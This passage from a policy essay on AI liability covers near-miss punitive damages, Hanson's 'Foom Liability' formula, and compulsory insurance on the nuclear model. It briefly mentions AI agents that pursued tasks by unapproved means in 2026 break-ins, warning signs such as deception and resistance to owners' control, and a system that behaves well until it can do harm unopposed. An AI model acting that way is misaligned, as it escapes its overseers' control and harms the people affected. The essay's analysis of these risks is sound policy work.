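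The same method works for the $500 billion developer, whose expected liability is $4.5 billion a year too low. Suppose its model also has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident with the same underlying cause as the catastrophe. The developer must pay an extra $90 billion for each such accident, because 5 percent of $90 billion is $4.5 billion. If it takes the precaution that halves the risk of catastrophe, the extra payment falls to $45 billion. Its total expected payments then fall by $2.5 billion a year, so the precaution is now well worth its $1 billion cost.

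The economist Robin Hanson proposed a related scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system suddenly and enormously improving itself. Hanson would make developers strictly liable, require insurance and set damages at D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the victims' loss, and legislators choose M and F. N is the number of warning signs, out of a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. The list includes self-improvement, intentional deception, theft and resistance to the owners' control.

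If M is $10 million and F is 3, a $100 million accident with four warning signs costs the developer about $8.9 billion, and one with six costs about $80 billion. Hanson wanted to leave juries less discretion, but each disputed sign a jury accepted would triple the damages. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and that the formula tracks the size of the risk only loosely. He is right about both, but even a crude formula lets a developer work out in advance what an accident would cost.

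Victims don't have to keep all the money under either scheme. Hanson later suggested that most of the extra should go to a much wider group. That would avoid enormous windfalls, but the victim and the developer could both gain by settling privately and leaving the wider group with nothing. A court would have to approve settlements for the scheme to work.

### What American courts would allow

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants courts to award them for ordinary negligence and under strict liability too, but does not expect them to do so on their own. Ramakrishnan thinks the existing rule may cover more conduct than it appears to. He believes a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk.

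Limits on the size of punitive awards are a bigger obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. With a limit of nine times, punitive damages for a $100 million accident could reach only $900 million, or 1 percent of the $90 billion required. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone harmed by an AI catastrophe.

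A 1993 Supreme Court decision gives Weil's proposal some support. It upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim much more. But Weil's proposal would extend that precedent a long way, because the scheme was deliberate and the potential victim was a party to the case.

A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement. Weil told AXRP that a statute might also ease the constitutional problem, because the Court is partly concerned that companies have fair warning of what they may owe. Fair warning alone seems unlikely to justify a ratio of 900 to 1. Without a change in constitutional law, near-miss damages could probably recover only a small part of the missing $4.5 billion.

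### Whether small accidents predict large ones

The scheme also depends on small accidents sharing causes with catastrophes. Otherwise a developer could prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the larger danger untouched. Weil's formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, tries to prevent this:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is the victim's punitive award, and N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. C_P is this victim's loss, and C_T is the expected total of all losses small enough for the developer to pay. E_P measures how far precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions halve the expected harm from the accident, E_P is 1 when they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 when they reduce it by only 10 percent. E_A is the average of E_P across all the smaller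 accidents.

For the $500 billion developer, N is $4.5 billion and C_T is 5 percent of $100 million, or $5 million. If all the accidents are of the same kind, the last fraction is 1 and the formula gives an award of $90 billion. If the developer then finds a cheap way to halve the number of small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, C_T falls to $2.5 million and the award doubles to $180 billion. The developer's expected punitive payments do not change, so it gains almost nothing from preventing only the small accidents.

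This works only if small accidents remain likely enough. If the yearly chance of one falls below about 0.9 percent, the award needed is more than the developer's $500 billion, so the developer again could not pay in full. If small accidents stop altogether, there are no lawsuits in which to award damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil recognises the danger that companies will prevent small accidents without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

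The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that AI systems give such warnings. Agents pursued a task by means nobody had approved, as in Weil's clinical trial, and their developers caught them. But people can learn only from accidents they detect, and a more capable system might behave well until it could do great harm without anyone stopping it.

Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. The $90 billion award assumes a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. A jury that chose 0.01 percent would award $9 billion, and one that chose 1 percent would award $900 billion and bankrupt the developer. Weil replies that regulators need such estimates too, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but a regulator who gets the number wrong can correct the rule the following year.

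Near-miss damages would also give developers a much stronger reason for secrecy, since one that hid its small accident would save $90 billion. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm or disclose it. He also suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent auditors. Directors could pay only a tiny part of a $5 trillion loss, but the threat of losing everything they own might influence them when the threat of their company's bankruptcy would not.

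### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance before they release a powerful model. The usual precedent is nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable and combined private and public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's coverage. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Act caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain, now roughly $16 billion.

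*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes adapting this model to AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and their liability would be capped. Weil rejects the cap. He argues that capping nuclear liability was acceptable because regulators knew how to make reactors safe, while nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI.

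The figures support Weil when the developer is rich. A $20 billion cap would cut the $500 billion developer's expected liability from $500 million a year to $20 million, while expected harm would be $5 billion a year. But for a start-up with $2 billion, compulsory insurance of $20 billion would raise the amount at stake tenfold. The sensible policy is to require insurance without capping liability at the amount insured.

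Little of this insurance exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Existing policies probably pay for most ordinary AI mistakes seen so far, but almost all exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI itself. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In the accounting example, the software company's policy might cover the $10 million break-in this year but exclude a similar one after the next renewal.

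Other insurers see an opportunity. Some at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for chatbot errors in 2025, and Trout works for a company that insures AI. These policies suit frequent, modest losses that insurers can learn to price, but they do little about catastrophes.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability may harm potential victims by raising the cost of insuring against injury. This matters most for ordinary accidents, because people can often insure themselves against those cheaply, whereas nobody can buy a policy against the collapse of the power grid that would still pay out afterwards.

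### Insurers as licensing bodies

If a developer may not release a model without insurance, an insurer's refusal blocks the release just as a regulator's would. Weil accepts that this is a hybrid of liability and prior regulation. He would have a regulator set the amount of cover based on how much harm the model could do. The developer could then release the model if it found an insurer or had enough capital of its own. Weil prefers this to a yes-or-no decision by the government because an insurer has to weigh the risk against a price.

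This system would stay decentralised if developers could choose among insurers, but they might not have that choice for catastrophe cover. Trout expects a few specialist insurers to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured. He thinks the market would probably fail above about $500 million. A blog post replying to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. If the market cannot supply that much, the requirement would amount to a ban, except for developers allowed to use their own money instead.

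Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover and would create an insurer to provide it. His first choice is a mutual owned by the developers. If they failed to set one up, the government would make existing insurers form a pool. He would also stop developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, as the largest otherwise would. He expects the result to be a monopoly, which he considers an advantage because an insurer with no rivals keeps the benefit of its safety research. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges safer ones less.

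This is a serious problem for anyone who supports liability because it spreads power. The insurer would decide which models the leading developers could release. If it were a mutual, a newcomer that grew large enough to need cover would have to satisfy an insurer owned by its competitors. Voters could not remove the insurer's managers, and a company refused cover might have no right of appeal. An insurer has one advantage over a licensing official, since it loses premiums when it refuses a safe model and pays claims when it accepts a dangerous one, but a monopoly can also raise its prices.

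Weil's option of letting developers use their own capital avoids the single gatekeeper but favours the richest companies. Legislators cannot escape this tradeoff entirely, but they could reduce it by requiring catastrophe cover only for the most dangerous models, making the insurer publish its criteria, and letting developers it refuses appeal to an independent body.

### Liability alongside safety rules

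Shavell's 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, showed that liability and rules set in advance can work better together than either does alone. A modest rule for every company makes up for liability's weakness against those that cannot pay or may escape a lawsuit. Liability can still push the most dangerous companies to do more than the rule requires, even though a regulator may be unable to identify them.

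Suppose ten developers each own $200 billion and could each cause a $1 trillion disaster. Eight have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and two have a risk of 0.7 percent, but the regulator does not know which are which. A basic safety programme costs $200 million a year and cuts either risk by 0.05 percentage points. A thorough programme costs $1.2 billion and cuts the risk to 0.01 percent at the safer eight and to 0.05 percent at the riskier two.

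| Rule | Eight safer developers | Two riskier developers | Harm prevented minus cost, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic programme required, no liability | Basic | Basic | $3 billion |
| Thorough programme required, no liability | Thorough | Thorough | $8.2 billion |
| Strict liability alone | None | Thorough | $10.6 billion |
| Strict liability, basic programme required | Basic | Thorough | $13 billion |

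Without liability, the regulator should require the thorough programme of all ten developers, even though it is wasteful for eight of them. With liability, the regulator can require less and get a better result. But if the developers owned only $100 billion each, the riskier two would no longer choose the thorough programme voluntarily, and requiring it of all ten would be best.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 1990 for a different reason. Under negligence, companies may not know how much care a court will demand. Some will take too little care because they expect to win in court, and others will take too much because they fear losing. A safety rule can correct for too little care, but it should again be less strict than it would be without liability. Their argument applies well to AI because courts have barely begun to define reasonable care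 for developers.

Both arguments support rules that address liability's particular weaknesses. A duty to report accidents reduces the reward for secrecy. Testing whether AI systems can help build biological weapons addresses a harm no company could pay for. Weil would accept some such rules, provided the statute expressly preserves victims' right to sue. Ramakrishnan now goes further and sees an urgent need for independent checks before harm occurs. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 he thought they were appearing.

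Buterin regards both liability and a hardware pause as stopgaps, and wants to use the time they gain to block the ways an AI might take over. Secure software would make computers harder to hack, better air filtering and faster vaccines would limit an engineered plague, and tools for checking information would make people harder to manipulate. Liability could speed up this work by making it expensive to neglect.

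However, a temporary measure has to take effect quickly, and courts develop liability one case at a time. Buterin feared that the world might have only five years, of which about three remain. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has already lasted longer than that without a trial. On such a timetable, only legislation could make clear to developers early enough what they would owe.
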